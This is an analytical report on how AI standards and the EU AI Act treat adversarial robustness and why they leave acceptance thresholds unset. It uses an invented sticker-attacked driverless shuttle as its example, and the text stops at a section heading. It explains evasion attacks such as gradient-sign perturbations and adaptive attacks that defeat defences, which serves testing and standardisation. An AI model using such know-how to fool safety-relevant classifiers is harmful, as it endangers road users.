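# The absence of acceptance thresholds for adversarial robustness in AI standards

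## Adversarial attacks, robustness measures and what an acceptance criterion contains

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. It began as a research topic and has since entered technical standards and law, most prominently the European Union's AI Act. AI standards tell organisations to test for it and to decide in advance what result is good enough, but they generally do not specify that result. The engineers who set a limit, the companies that argue their product meets it, and the assessors who judge that argument must first agree on what to measure and then get the number from somewhere else.

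### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known one from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled "panda". For each pixel's red, green and blue values, they worked out whether a small increase or a small decrease would push the classifier further from the right answer, then moved every value by the same tiny step in the harmful direction. The step was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

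Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying input values by weights and adding up the products. If there are *n* values, the weights have average size *m*, and each value shifts by ε in the harmful direction, the sum changes by ε*mn*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to see individually can add up to a large change in the sum. It is still unclear whether this fully explains the effect. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked networks at four image resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose, but they could not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks was responsible.

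The alteration can also be visible and physical. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how researchers defeated a road sign classifier under a range of real-world conditions by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Both cases are evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters its input, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding mislabelled photographs of stop signs. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282), treats the two as separate threats with separate tests. What follows deals mainly with evasion.

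### Three measures and a worked example

Any measurement of robustness starts from a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, while black-box attackers know little or nothing about how it works and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

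The usual way to state what the attacker can do is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest alteration the attacker is assumed to make, in a stated measure of size. If *x* is the original input and *x′* the altered one, the budget requires

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for the measure of size, which determines what ε limits. The most common measure in image research, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. Under it, ε = 8/255 means that each value may move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another, ℓ0, is the number of values that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

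With a budget in place, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right when each is attacked within it:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{inputs still right under every alteration of size} \le \varepsilon}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

Testers cannot try every possible alteration to an image, and *RobustBlack*, a 2024 study of black-box attacks, points out that calculating robustness exactly is intractable in general. Testers therefore run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. That count is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may cause the model to misclassify some of those images.

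Attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side. It is the share of attack attempts, under stated conditions, that produce the wrong behaviour. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only inputs that the model got right to begin with:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs right when clean and wrong under attack}}{\text{inputs right when clean}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right, and 630 of those are still right after an attack. (The figures are invented.) Robust accuracy is 630/1,000, or 63%. The attack flipped 270 of the 900 images it had any work to do on, so its success rate is 30%. The two figures fit together through clean accuracy:

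$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.63$$

Under the definition above, the success rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy only if the model has perfect clean accuracy, so here it is 30% rather than 37%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all the test inputs, including those the model got wrong without an attack, and on that definition 37% is correct. When an attacker gets several tries at each input, the rate also depends on how the tries are counted. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports one rate that counts an input as lost if any try succeeds and another that counts every try separately. If the attacker made ten tries at each of the 900 images, and only one try succeeded on each of the 270 lost images, the rate per try would be 270/9,000, or 3%. The same test could therefore be reported as having a success rate of 3%, 30% or 37%.

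### Why "63% robust" means nothing by itself

Measured robustness can depend more on the attack than on the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-examined a defence that combines a network's internal outputs over several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. They trained it with its developers' code on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and set the perturbation budget at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack, the package of attacks that most researchers use. They then designed an attack specifically for this defence. They removed the component that was hiding useful information from the attack, made adversarial examples against the simplified network, applied them to the full one, and averaged over the defence's random noise. Robust accuracy fell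 to 10.9%. A developer who had correctly run only AutoAttack would therefore have overstated robust accuracy by a factor of more than five.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained on adversarial examples scored 46.5% under one standard attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, with the same 1,000 images and the same budget of 4/255. Results also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result that any known attack achieved, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A tester using the second library would have certified some weak models as strong.

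The budget affects the result just as directly. The first version of the Zhang evaluation had a bug that allowed alterations up to ten times the permitted size, and it reported robustness near zero on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) enforced the budget in a preliminary test and reported a figure above 20%. The corrected evaluation reported 13.6%. Changing the budget can also change how defences rank against each other. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied ε around the value that a leading benchmark uses, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

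The threat model also includes what the attacker knows about the defence. *DRIFT* (2025) compares defences that clean up an image before the classifier processes it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. The robust accuracy of the older defences of this kind drops close to zero against an attacker who takes the clean-up step into account. Robust accuracy for such a defence therefore depends on what the attacker knew, and a figure quoted without that information is incomplete.

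### The five parts of an acceptance criterion

Even with all of that stated, 63% is only a result. To turn it into a pass or a fail takes an acceptance criterion, the complete rule for passing. Usage varies. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, apply the term more narrowly, to the condition that a result must meet, such as a minimum accuracy, and list the test procedure separately. The wider sense is safer for adversarial testing, since a minimum accuracy can be easy or impossible to reach depending on everything around it. In that sense a criterion has five parts:

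- the measure, including what goes in the denominator;
- the threat model, including the perturbation budget;
- the test procedure: which inputs, which attacks, how many tries, and who runs them;
- the limit, or threshold, which is the number that the result must reach or stay under;
- the statistical confidence with which the test must show it.

Here is a specimen for the classifier above, again with invented figures:

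> The classifier's robust accuracy, measured over all test images, shall be at least 60%, shown with 95% confidence, against an attacker who fully knows the model and its defences and may change each colour value by at most 8/255. A tester independent of the developer shall draw 1,000 images at random from the agreed test set and attack each with both AutoAttack and an attack adapted to this model. The tester shall count an image as lost if any attempt succeeds.

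Each clause in that criterion rules out a way of passing without being robust. The confidence requirement is the clause people most often omit. With 630 survivors out of 1,000, a tester can be 95% confident that the true survival rate under these attacks is above 60%, though only just. With 63 out of 100, the observed share is the same, but the tester can be confident only that the true rate is above about 55%, so the classifier fails.

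### Standards, law and assurance arguments

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed rules or guidance for a product, process or test. In international and European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet, while "should" marks a recommendation, which they may depart from. Annexes are either normative (part of the rules) or informative (explanatory). A technical report is informative throughout, so it contains no requirements to conform to. A draft has no settled status. prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC circulated for comment in May 2026, carries a warning on its cover that the text may change without notice and "shall not be referred to as a European Standard".

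Law applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it, while a standard normally binds only those who adopt it or sign a contract that names it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This duty falls on the provider, which is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. As Owotogbe and colleagues set out, a provider in breach faces a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. NIST's guidance on adversarial machine learning, by contrast, is voluntary. A harmonised standard is also voluntary, since a provider can show conformity in another way, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC is writing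 prEN 18282 at the European Commission's request to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claim might be that altered images will not make the classifier above cause unacceptable harm in that use. The test record is evidence, and the reasons explain why it supports the claim. They might be that real attackers are no stronger than the tester was, that the test images resemble those the classifier will process, and that the remaining errors are tolerable. A critic can accept every number in the test record and still reject the argument, for instance because the likely attacker will use stickers and the tester used faint changes to pixels. Owotogbe and colleagues point out more generally that evidence of robustness under one kind of change does not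 establish it under another. Meeting an acceptance criterion is therefore one step in an assurance argument, which must also justify the choice of criterion.

### The shuttle

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a driverless shuttle that carries passengers at low speed along a fixed route with several stop signs. A camera films the road ahead, and a neural network detects the signs. An attacker puts a printed, patterned sticker on one of them. People still see a stop sign, but the network may miss it, and the shuttle may then drive into the junction without stopping. A budget of 8/255 per colour value describes this attack poorly, because the sticker changes a small part of the image a lot. The area of the sign that the sticker covers would be a more natural measure of the attack's size.

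Attacks like this have worked on commercially available cars, but not often. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Two combinations worked every time and 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Part of the reason seems to be that once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have driven past, so the sticker has to work at every moment when a detection could occur. A sticker with an independent 90% chance of working at each of twenty such moments would hide the sign for the whole approach only about 12% of the time. An acceptance criterion therefore has to specify whether it limits how often a sticker fools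 the network or how often it makes the vehicle run the sign.

As a second layer of protection, the shuttle carries a map of every permanent stop sign on the route and slows for those signs whether or not the camera detects them. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, triggers the brakes when something is in the way. But the map lacks temporary signs put up by road crews, and the lidar brakes for a van already in the shuttle's path but not for one about to enter an empty junction. The danger that remains with both safeguards in place is called the residual risk. Safety engineers already have ways of grading how dependable such safeguards must be, including the safety integrity levels of the standard IEC 61508.

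## Reading the standards: what they require and which numbers they leave out

A company building this shuttle would probably look for its limit in the standards on AI before deriving one from general safety engineering. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, collected 886 published and draft standards from five technical committees that deal with AI, cybersecurity and testing. After checking titles and scopes, they kept 47 relevant to robust and secure AI for safety-critical uses. They studied two closely, Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, because both deal directly with the robustness of neural networks.

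A standard can help the company by supplying a measure, supplying a test method, requiring the company to set a threshold, or supplying the threshold itself. Measures and test methods are easy to find. Fewer standards require a company to set a threshold, and the clearest such requirement is in a draft. No AI robustness standard discussed here is known to contain a numerical threshold, though it is unclear whether IEEE 3129 and prEN 18282 do.

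### ISO/IEC 24029-3: the duty to set a threshold

The most explicit rules on thresholds are in Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), written by a joint subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. The text, dated 8 December 2025, is a draft international standard (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3), a stage at which others can still review it and comment. The German edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), went on sale as a draft in February 2026, and the German project page still listed ISO/IEC 24029-3 as a draft at the end of May. The wording may have changed since, so anyone citing it should first check ISO's catalogue for a final edition.

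Clause titles are a safer guide to the draft than clause numbers, because the numbers in the online copy do not match its cross-references. For example, one cross-reference points to subclause 7.3.3 for instructions on setting a threshold, but 7.3.3 in that copy belongs to a method that should not be used for pass-or-fail decisions.

The duty begins before design starts, at the stage the draft calls inception. The organisation must specify its robustness objectives and the metrics for them, define thresholds, and justify its choices in the documentation. If designers later discover a new risk, they must define a new threshold for it. Testers then check each part of the system's domain (the range of inputs it is built to handle) against that part's threshold. The shuttle's maker might need one threshold for stickers in daylight and another for dusk. It would also have to test meaningful combinations,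 such as a sticker on a wet sign.

The thresholds still apply after the test. Engineers often simplify a network's arithmetic so that it can run on a vehicle's computer, and under the draft they should check that the simplified version still meets the thresholds. Once the shuttle is in service, its operator must regularly collect fresh data from the route and check the network against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

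### Three pass rules

The draft describes five kinds of assessment and gives a pass rule for three of them.

"Robustness assessment based on performance drops" is the simplest method. Testers measure performance in expected and then unexpected conditions, and the system counts as robust if the drop is below a threshold. The draft gives adversarial testing as one example. The invented classifier described earlier got 90% of clean images right and 63% of attacked ones. With a drop of 27 percentage points, it would pass if the threshold were 30 points and fail if it were 25.

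However, the size of a drop doesn't show how accurate the classifier was to begin with. A poor classifier that falls from 60% to 55% passes both thresholds, although it gets nearly half of the attacked images wrong. Anyone applying this rule to attacks should also set a minimum robust accuracy.

Read literally, the rule also does not fit the draft's own example. It defines the drop as the difference between performance on in-domain and out-of-domain data, but the clause "In-domain robustness assessment" places adversarial examples inside the domain. The sensible reading is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and an acceptance criterion should state this explicitly.

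"Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation" is for disturbances that testers understand well enough to model explicitly. They apply the disturbance to many inputs and count the failures. ISO/IEC takes its examples from language software: testers swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a message, and check that the output stays the same. The system passes if the percentage of failed tests is lower than the threshold. This is the closest match to an attack success rate. The shuttle's maker could drive up to a stickered sign 400 times and count the approaches on which the network misses it. Twelve misses would be a failure rate of 3%. (These figures, like all the shuttle's, are invented.)

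"Assessment through statistical reliability engineering" is for failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Testers estimate the probability that the network violates a required property, such as giving the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the original. One technique, multi-level splitting, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. The steps might be the network's confidence in the right answer falling below 90%, then below 80%, and so on until the answer changes. If *A*₁ to *A*ₖ are the intermediate steps,

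$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(\text{failure} \mid A_k)$$

If there are six factors and each is one in ten, their product is one in a million. Testers can estimate each factor from a few thousand samples, but they would need millions to see the whole failure occur by chance. The system passes if the estimated probability is below a critical probability fixed beforehand.

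That probability depends on how the testers draw their samples, so it is risky to use as evidence about attacks. The method is better suited to accidents such as dirt and glare. If one random sticker pattern in a million hides the stop sign, the violation probability is one in a million, and the network might pass comfortably. But an attacker who can compute the harmful pattern will use it every time, and may succeed on every approach to the sign.

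For all three rules, the organisation must set the threshold before the assessment and base it on the task, the domain, the use case and context, the existing body of knowledge, and good practice. The draft contains no formula for turning these factors into a number, no default value and no worked example of a threshold.

The draft also omits statistical confidence, one of the five parts of an acceptance criterion, so a company could follow it fully and still have an incomplete criterion. Each rule compares the measured or estimated result directly with the threshold, so 37 failures in 100 attacked images would pass a limit of 40%, although the specimen criterion given earlier rejected the same result.

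### Methods for comparing models only

Two other kinds of assessment come without a pass rule. In "Assessment through separability metrics", the tester estimates a lower bound on the size of the smallest alteration that could change the network's answer. The method in the draft's example relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which an output can change as the input changes. Suppose the network's score for "stop sign" is ahead of the next-best label by *g*, and an alteration of size 1 can reduce that lead by at most *L*. Then

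$$\text{smallest alteration that changes the answer} \ge \frac{g}{L}$$

With a lead of 2 and an *L* of 50, no alteration smaller than 0.04 can change the answer. But *L* is hard to find. Testers sample the slope at many points near the image, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs such as floods, to estimate the steepest slope, which may lie at a point they did not sample. If they miss a steep spot and the real *L* is 100, the correct bound is 0.02, half their estimate.

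"Robustness assessment through curvature analysis" concerns the shape formed by a network's outputs. The theory is that networks with simpler, less curved shapes are more robust.

ISO/IEC recommends using both methods to compare models "and not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". The draft barely explains why, but the reasons are fairly clear from how the methods work. An estimate that tends to be too high can still rank two networks correctly if it is too high for both by a similar amount, but it cannot guarantee that no sticker below a certain size will hide the sign. Curvature is even further from providing a usable limit, because the draft gives no way to convert a curvature score into missed stop signs.

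### Two sentences on attacks

The passage on attacks, "Measuring adversarial robustness", is only two sentences long. It is the last subclause before the bibliography, in a clause about choosing datasets. Testers can calculate the misclassification rate when inputs undergo "a fixed maximum input perturbation". They can create the perturbations with methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the one-step attack that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon, or Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the perturbation limit whenever it exceeds it.

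The "fixed maximum" is a perturbation budget, but the passage gives no value for it. The passage also doesn't name a measure of size, so the user has to choose one before ε means anything. Both sentences use "can", which in standards language expresses a possibility and is even weaker than "should". A tester could run only the one-step attack, report a flattering result, and still be following the passage.

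The misclassification rate is also a third way of scoring the same test. It covers all the input samples, so it is 37% for the invented classifier, compared with a performance drop of 27 points and an attack success rate of 30%. If a contract sets "a limit of 35% under ISO/IEC 24029-3" without naming the measure, the developer and the customer can disagree about whether the classifier passed and both be right.

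### Setting the threshold after the first results

The draft also has an exception to the rule that thresholds come first. An organisation that sets none at inception must define one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". The organisation still sets the threshold before the formal test, but its developers can first measure how well their own model performs.

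Suppose the shuttle's developers find in early trials that a sticker makes the network miss the sign on 22% of approaches. They set the limit at 25%, run the formal test, measure 23% and pass. They have set a threshold before the assessment, as the draft requires, but the test shows only that the network performs about as well as it did in the trials. It doesn't establish whether missing nearly a quarter of stickered signs is tolerable at a junction. The developers still have to justify the threshold in the documentation, and the model's earlier performance is a poor justification. An assessor should ask when they set the threshold and when they first saw results under attack.

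### Parts 1 and 2 of the series

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1), so any limit it contained would not be binding. It mainly catalogues measures, from accuracy and precision to the average size of prediction errors, and divides test methods into statistical methods, formal methods that rely on proof, and empirical methods such as field trials. A robustness property assessed by statistics consists of one or more thresholds on chosen metrics, and the choice depends on the case. A system is robust if its drop in performance is "sufficiently low". The report's example of a well-defined robustness goal also sets no limit. It requires the network to cope with inputs that differ from its training data but come from the same domain, and it takes its metrics from a list.

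Part 1's workflow is looser than the draft Part 3's. Under Part 1, when a system misses its test objectives, testers return to an earlier step, where they may modify or add metrics. That is normal during development, but in an acceptance test it would let a team change the measure after seeing the result. This is a good reason to adopt Part 3's rule about fixing thresholds in advance, even while Part 3 is still a draft.

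Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a published standard on formal methods, which aim to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only a sample. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For classifiers, the standard recommends a stability criterion, which establishes whether the output stays the same throughout a domain. Whoever writes the criterion must define the inputs and outputs it covers and the stability they expect. The criterion may check whether the variation is under a threshold, which the user supplies.

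A proof of stability allows no failures inside the domain, so the missing number becomes the size of the domain, which the user has to choose. For the shuttle, the domain might be every sticker pattern covering up to 5% of the sign, or up to 15%. The user may also need to set an acceptable failure rate, because verifying local properties is more common, and a proof about one photograph does not extend to the next. If the shuttle's maker attempts proofs for 1,000 photographs and gets 820 proofs, 50 counterexamples and 130 inconclusive results, somebody must decide whether 82% is enough and whether an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

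ISO/IEC 24029-2 includes some numbers to illustrate how to write down a property or a domain. One example describes a picture of a car that the network should still recognise after any rotation within 5 degrees. Another describes a face-detection system that needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically more than 70% of the face in view. Neither example is a requirement, so a supplier would be wrong to claim that the standard requires robustness to 5-degree rotations.

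### ETSI and NIST

A standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, has stronger wording and less measurement. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems to ensure that those systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Developers must have models security-tested before release, and operators must test again before deployment. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills. The standard does not define a measure of withstanding an attack or prescribe a test for it.

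The same standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place, so ETSI plainly does not expect a system to "withstand" every attack. The nearest thing to an acceptance limit is a provision that operators apply controls in line with "their corporate risk tolerance". One shuttle operator might tolerate missing a sign on one in 100 attacked approaches and another on one in 10,000, and both could claim to comply. A companion specification, ETSI TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating systems against the standard, so an assessor could look there for anything more specific.

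ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) compares twenty techniques for attacking a model by what the attacker needs to know, how much computing they take and how close the altered input stays to the original, which ETSI calls the quality of the examples. On quality, it rates the Fast Gradient Sign Method low, Projected Gradient Descent medium and an attack by Carlini and Wagner "very high". The two lower-rated methods are the ones ISO/IEC names in its short passage on attacks. When a test limits the size of alterations, an attack that needs larger ones will succeed on fewer inputs, so the choice of method can decide whether a system passes.

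ETSI's report also says that testers need to make sure the system has not learned to recognise the test's adversarial examples and behave differently on them. The report covers only the machine-learning component, not its integration with the rest of the system, so for the shuttle it would apply to the sign detector and not to whether the vehicle stops. An individual test case fails if it reveals a vulnerability and passes otherwise, but this does not determine how many failures the component as a whole may have. The report's "Stop criteria" clause is for deciding when testers have done enough testing, not whether the system is good enough.

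NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, explains how to organise risk management but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides useful vocabulary for a threat model. Neither document sets a limit on how many attacks may succeed, so a supplier's statement that a system "follows NIST" does not show how many do. ETSI lists both documents among the background references of EN 304 223 and notes that conformity does not depend on them.

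### IEEE 3129: a score, and perhaps a pass mark

The best candidate for a published standard with a numerical acceptance threshold is IEEE 3129, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023), from the engineers' association IEEE. It covers only image recognition services, so a common limit is easier to imagine than in a standard for every neural network. It specifies tests and indicators for adversarial attacks and for common corruptions, meaning accidental damage to an image such as noise.

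According to a catalogue entry for IEEE 3129, the standard "specifies robustness requirements", and independent laboratories can use it to "score individual algorithmic implementations". The standard could do both without setting a pass mark. A requirement may only oblige the laboratory to run certain attacks and report the results, and a score may rank services without dividing them into passes and failures. IEEE's own page has "robustness attack threats" where the catalogue entry has "robustness requirements", which weakens the evidence for a pass mark but does not rule one out.

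Neither description mentions a minimum score, but confirming that there is none would require buying the 34-page standard. If it does contain one, the shuttle's maker would have to show two things before using it: that IEEE's attacks resemble printed stickers seen from a moving vehicle, and that a score for recognising images predicts how often the shuttle stops.

IEEE 3168-2024, a sister standard for services that process language, defines robustness metrics and how to calculate them. Its public summary does not mention a limit either.

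### prEN 18282: a clause called "Acceptance criteria"

prEN 18282, the draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is the other place where a number could be. It could also matter most in practice if it becomes a harmonised standard. It does not have that status yet: the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft still lists it as "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act.

The contents list includes a clause on adversarial testing, with subclauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. It also lists a clause titled "Acceptance criteria" later in the same part. The stated scope also includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a goal related to a given vulnerability.

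The title "Acceptance criteria" does not show whether the clause contains a limit or requires the provider to set one. The length of the clause is only a small clue. The next clause begins on the same page, so this one has little room for a table of limits by type of system but plenty for a single figure. The phrase "objective criteria" does not resolve the question, because a criterion can be objective without being numerical. For example, a rule that an independent tester must try every attack on an agreed list would be objective, because anyone can check whether the tester did so.

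The introduction suggests case-by-case judgement. CEN-CENELEC aims for an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity given the system's purpose and context, and does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft leaves the overall risk management process to other work, including a separate draft, prEN 18228. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" but gives no size for the perturbation. A single limit for every high-risk system would be hard to reconcile with these points, but the evidence is indirect. A provider who needs an answer should obtain the full draft and read the clause, then check the final version, because comments may change it.

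### The European robustness standard

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for harmonised standards, with robustness and cybersecurity listed separately. The draft standard prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. Work on robustness is much further behind, and the records of it are confusing.

CEN-CENELEC first combined robustness with accuracy in a single project, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an early German record of the project, describes Part 2 as covering both. The comment period on the combined draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the project entry from ISS, the Serbian standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025).

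Since then the contents of Part 2 seem to have changed. A newer DIN entry keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" but has an abstract about transparency, and in the version of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* on the standards portal StandICT, Part 2 is titled "Transparency". Two new projects began on 4 August 2026, which DIN lists as Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness". Neither has a listed draft. The most likely explanation is that the committee split the combined draft, although none of these records explicitly confirms this.

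Other parts of the series are further along. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1, on logging, went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026. According to DIN, the German enquiry on Part 3, on human oversight, ran until 7 October. The title of Part 2 could mislead readers waiting for the robustness text. DIN lists a German draft for January 2027, still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract suggests it will cover transparency.

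The delay may matter less for deliberate attacks than it seems. prEN 18282 covers adversarial examples and includes the clause on adversarial testing, so a European limit for sticker attacks would fit better there than in Part 5. But without a draft of Part 5, it is impossible to tell how the two documents will divide the subject, or whether the shuttle's maker will need separate criteria for stickers and for dirt on the lens.

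### How far the claim holds

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 and ETSI EN 304 223 contain no numerical limit on adversarial robustness. The technical reports and NIST's guidance could not impose one. The public descriptions of IEEE 3129 and prEN 18282 mention no limit, but that is weaker evidence than finding none in the full text, so the evidence does not establish that every major standard lacks one. These findings also cover only general standards for AI robustness and security. Some certification schemes and benchmarks publish limits, and documents that connect AI with functional safety, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, take a different approach to the problem.

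| Document | Measure | Test method | Duty to set a threshold | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (draft) | Performance drop, failure rate, probability of violation | Yes | Yes, before the assessment | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (technical report) | Many | Overview | No | None binding |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (standard) | Stability and related properties | Formal proof | Must define the stability expected and where it applies | None in the stability criterion; figures in examples |
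| ETSI EN 304 223 (standard) | None | Duty to test, no method | No; refers to corporate risk tolerance | None |
| ETSI TR 104 066 (technical report) | Size of alteration | Twenty attack techniques | No | None binding |
| NIST framework and taxonomy (voluntary) | Vocabulary for threat models | No set test | No; organisations choose their risk tolerance | None binding |
| IEEE 3129 (standard) | Indicators and a score | Yes | Not in the public description | Not in the public description |
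| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 (draft) | Not in the public part | Clause on adversarial testing | Clause titled "Acceptance criteria" | Not in the public part |
| DIN EN 18229-5, Robustness (project) | No draft listed | No draft listed | No draft listed | No draft listed |

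## Why standards leave the numbers out, and the case for supplying them

The drafting rules for ISO and IEC committees partly explain why a standard can require a threshold without giving one. *Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021) allows only objectively verifiable requirements and bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong". It also bars committees from specifying a product's reliability unless a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. A requirement such as "No attacker shall hide the sign on more than 1% of approaches" would be hard to defend under those rules, because a test covers only the attacks that testers know. A duty to choose a threshold and document the reasons is easier to verify, because an auditor can read the documentation.

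The rules don't forbid numbers, though. A committee could write "no more than 1% of approaches under the attacks listed in Annex A", and a tester could check it. Some of the other reasons for leaving out a limit are much stronger than others.

### Whether one limit can suit every system

The most common reason for leaving the numbers out is that the right limit depends on the system. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in detail for the EU AI Act. It points out that under the usual definitions of robustness, someone still has to decide which alterations count, which aspect of performance matters and how stable it must be.

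The "robustness of what" is the performance that must stay stable. A video filter for children should let through only safe videos, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alerts to catch most shoplifters. The "robustness to what" covers the disturbances the system must withstand. For the shuttle, the "of what" might be stopping at signs without braking for imaginary ones, and the "to what" would include printed stickers.

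Three things determine which disturbances matter and how to test for them, according to Tamponi and colleagues:

- The use case covers the field, the task and the surroundings. Protection from attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.
- The data differ in quantity, quality and type. Poor data can also make a model trained on adversarial examples look more robust than it is, because it holds up only against weak attacks.
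- Models differ in their weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network, can improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

Their main example compares two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In the first, researchers attacked a kidney cancer classifier with six methods, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States, without attacking it. Both studies measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A standard that allowed AUROC to fall by at most 0.05 (an invented figure) would therefore limit the effect of attacks in the first study and of a change in population in the second.

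The comparison shows only that researchers chose different tests, not that the systems needed different ones. Someone could tamper with a chest X-ray too. The three drivers also don't affect the threshold equally. The data and the model affect which attacks a tester should run and what result is achievable, but the number of missed stop signs people can tolerate at a junction depends on the use case, not on which network the shuttle uses.

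Even a single model can need different thresholds in different roles. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but a lower level of accuracy may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The paper concludes that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across the AI Act's high-risk systems. Its argument is about accuracy, but it also applies to robustness against attacks.

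Variation in the likely harm and attacks is a convincing reason not to set one number for all high-risk AI, but a much weaker reason not to set a number for low-speed shuttles on public roads, where both are similar from one product to the next.

### Budgets for images, text and tables

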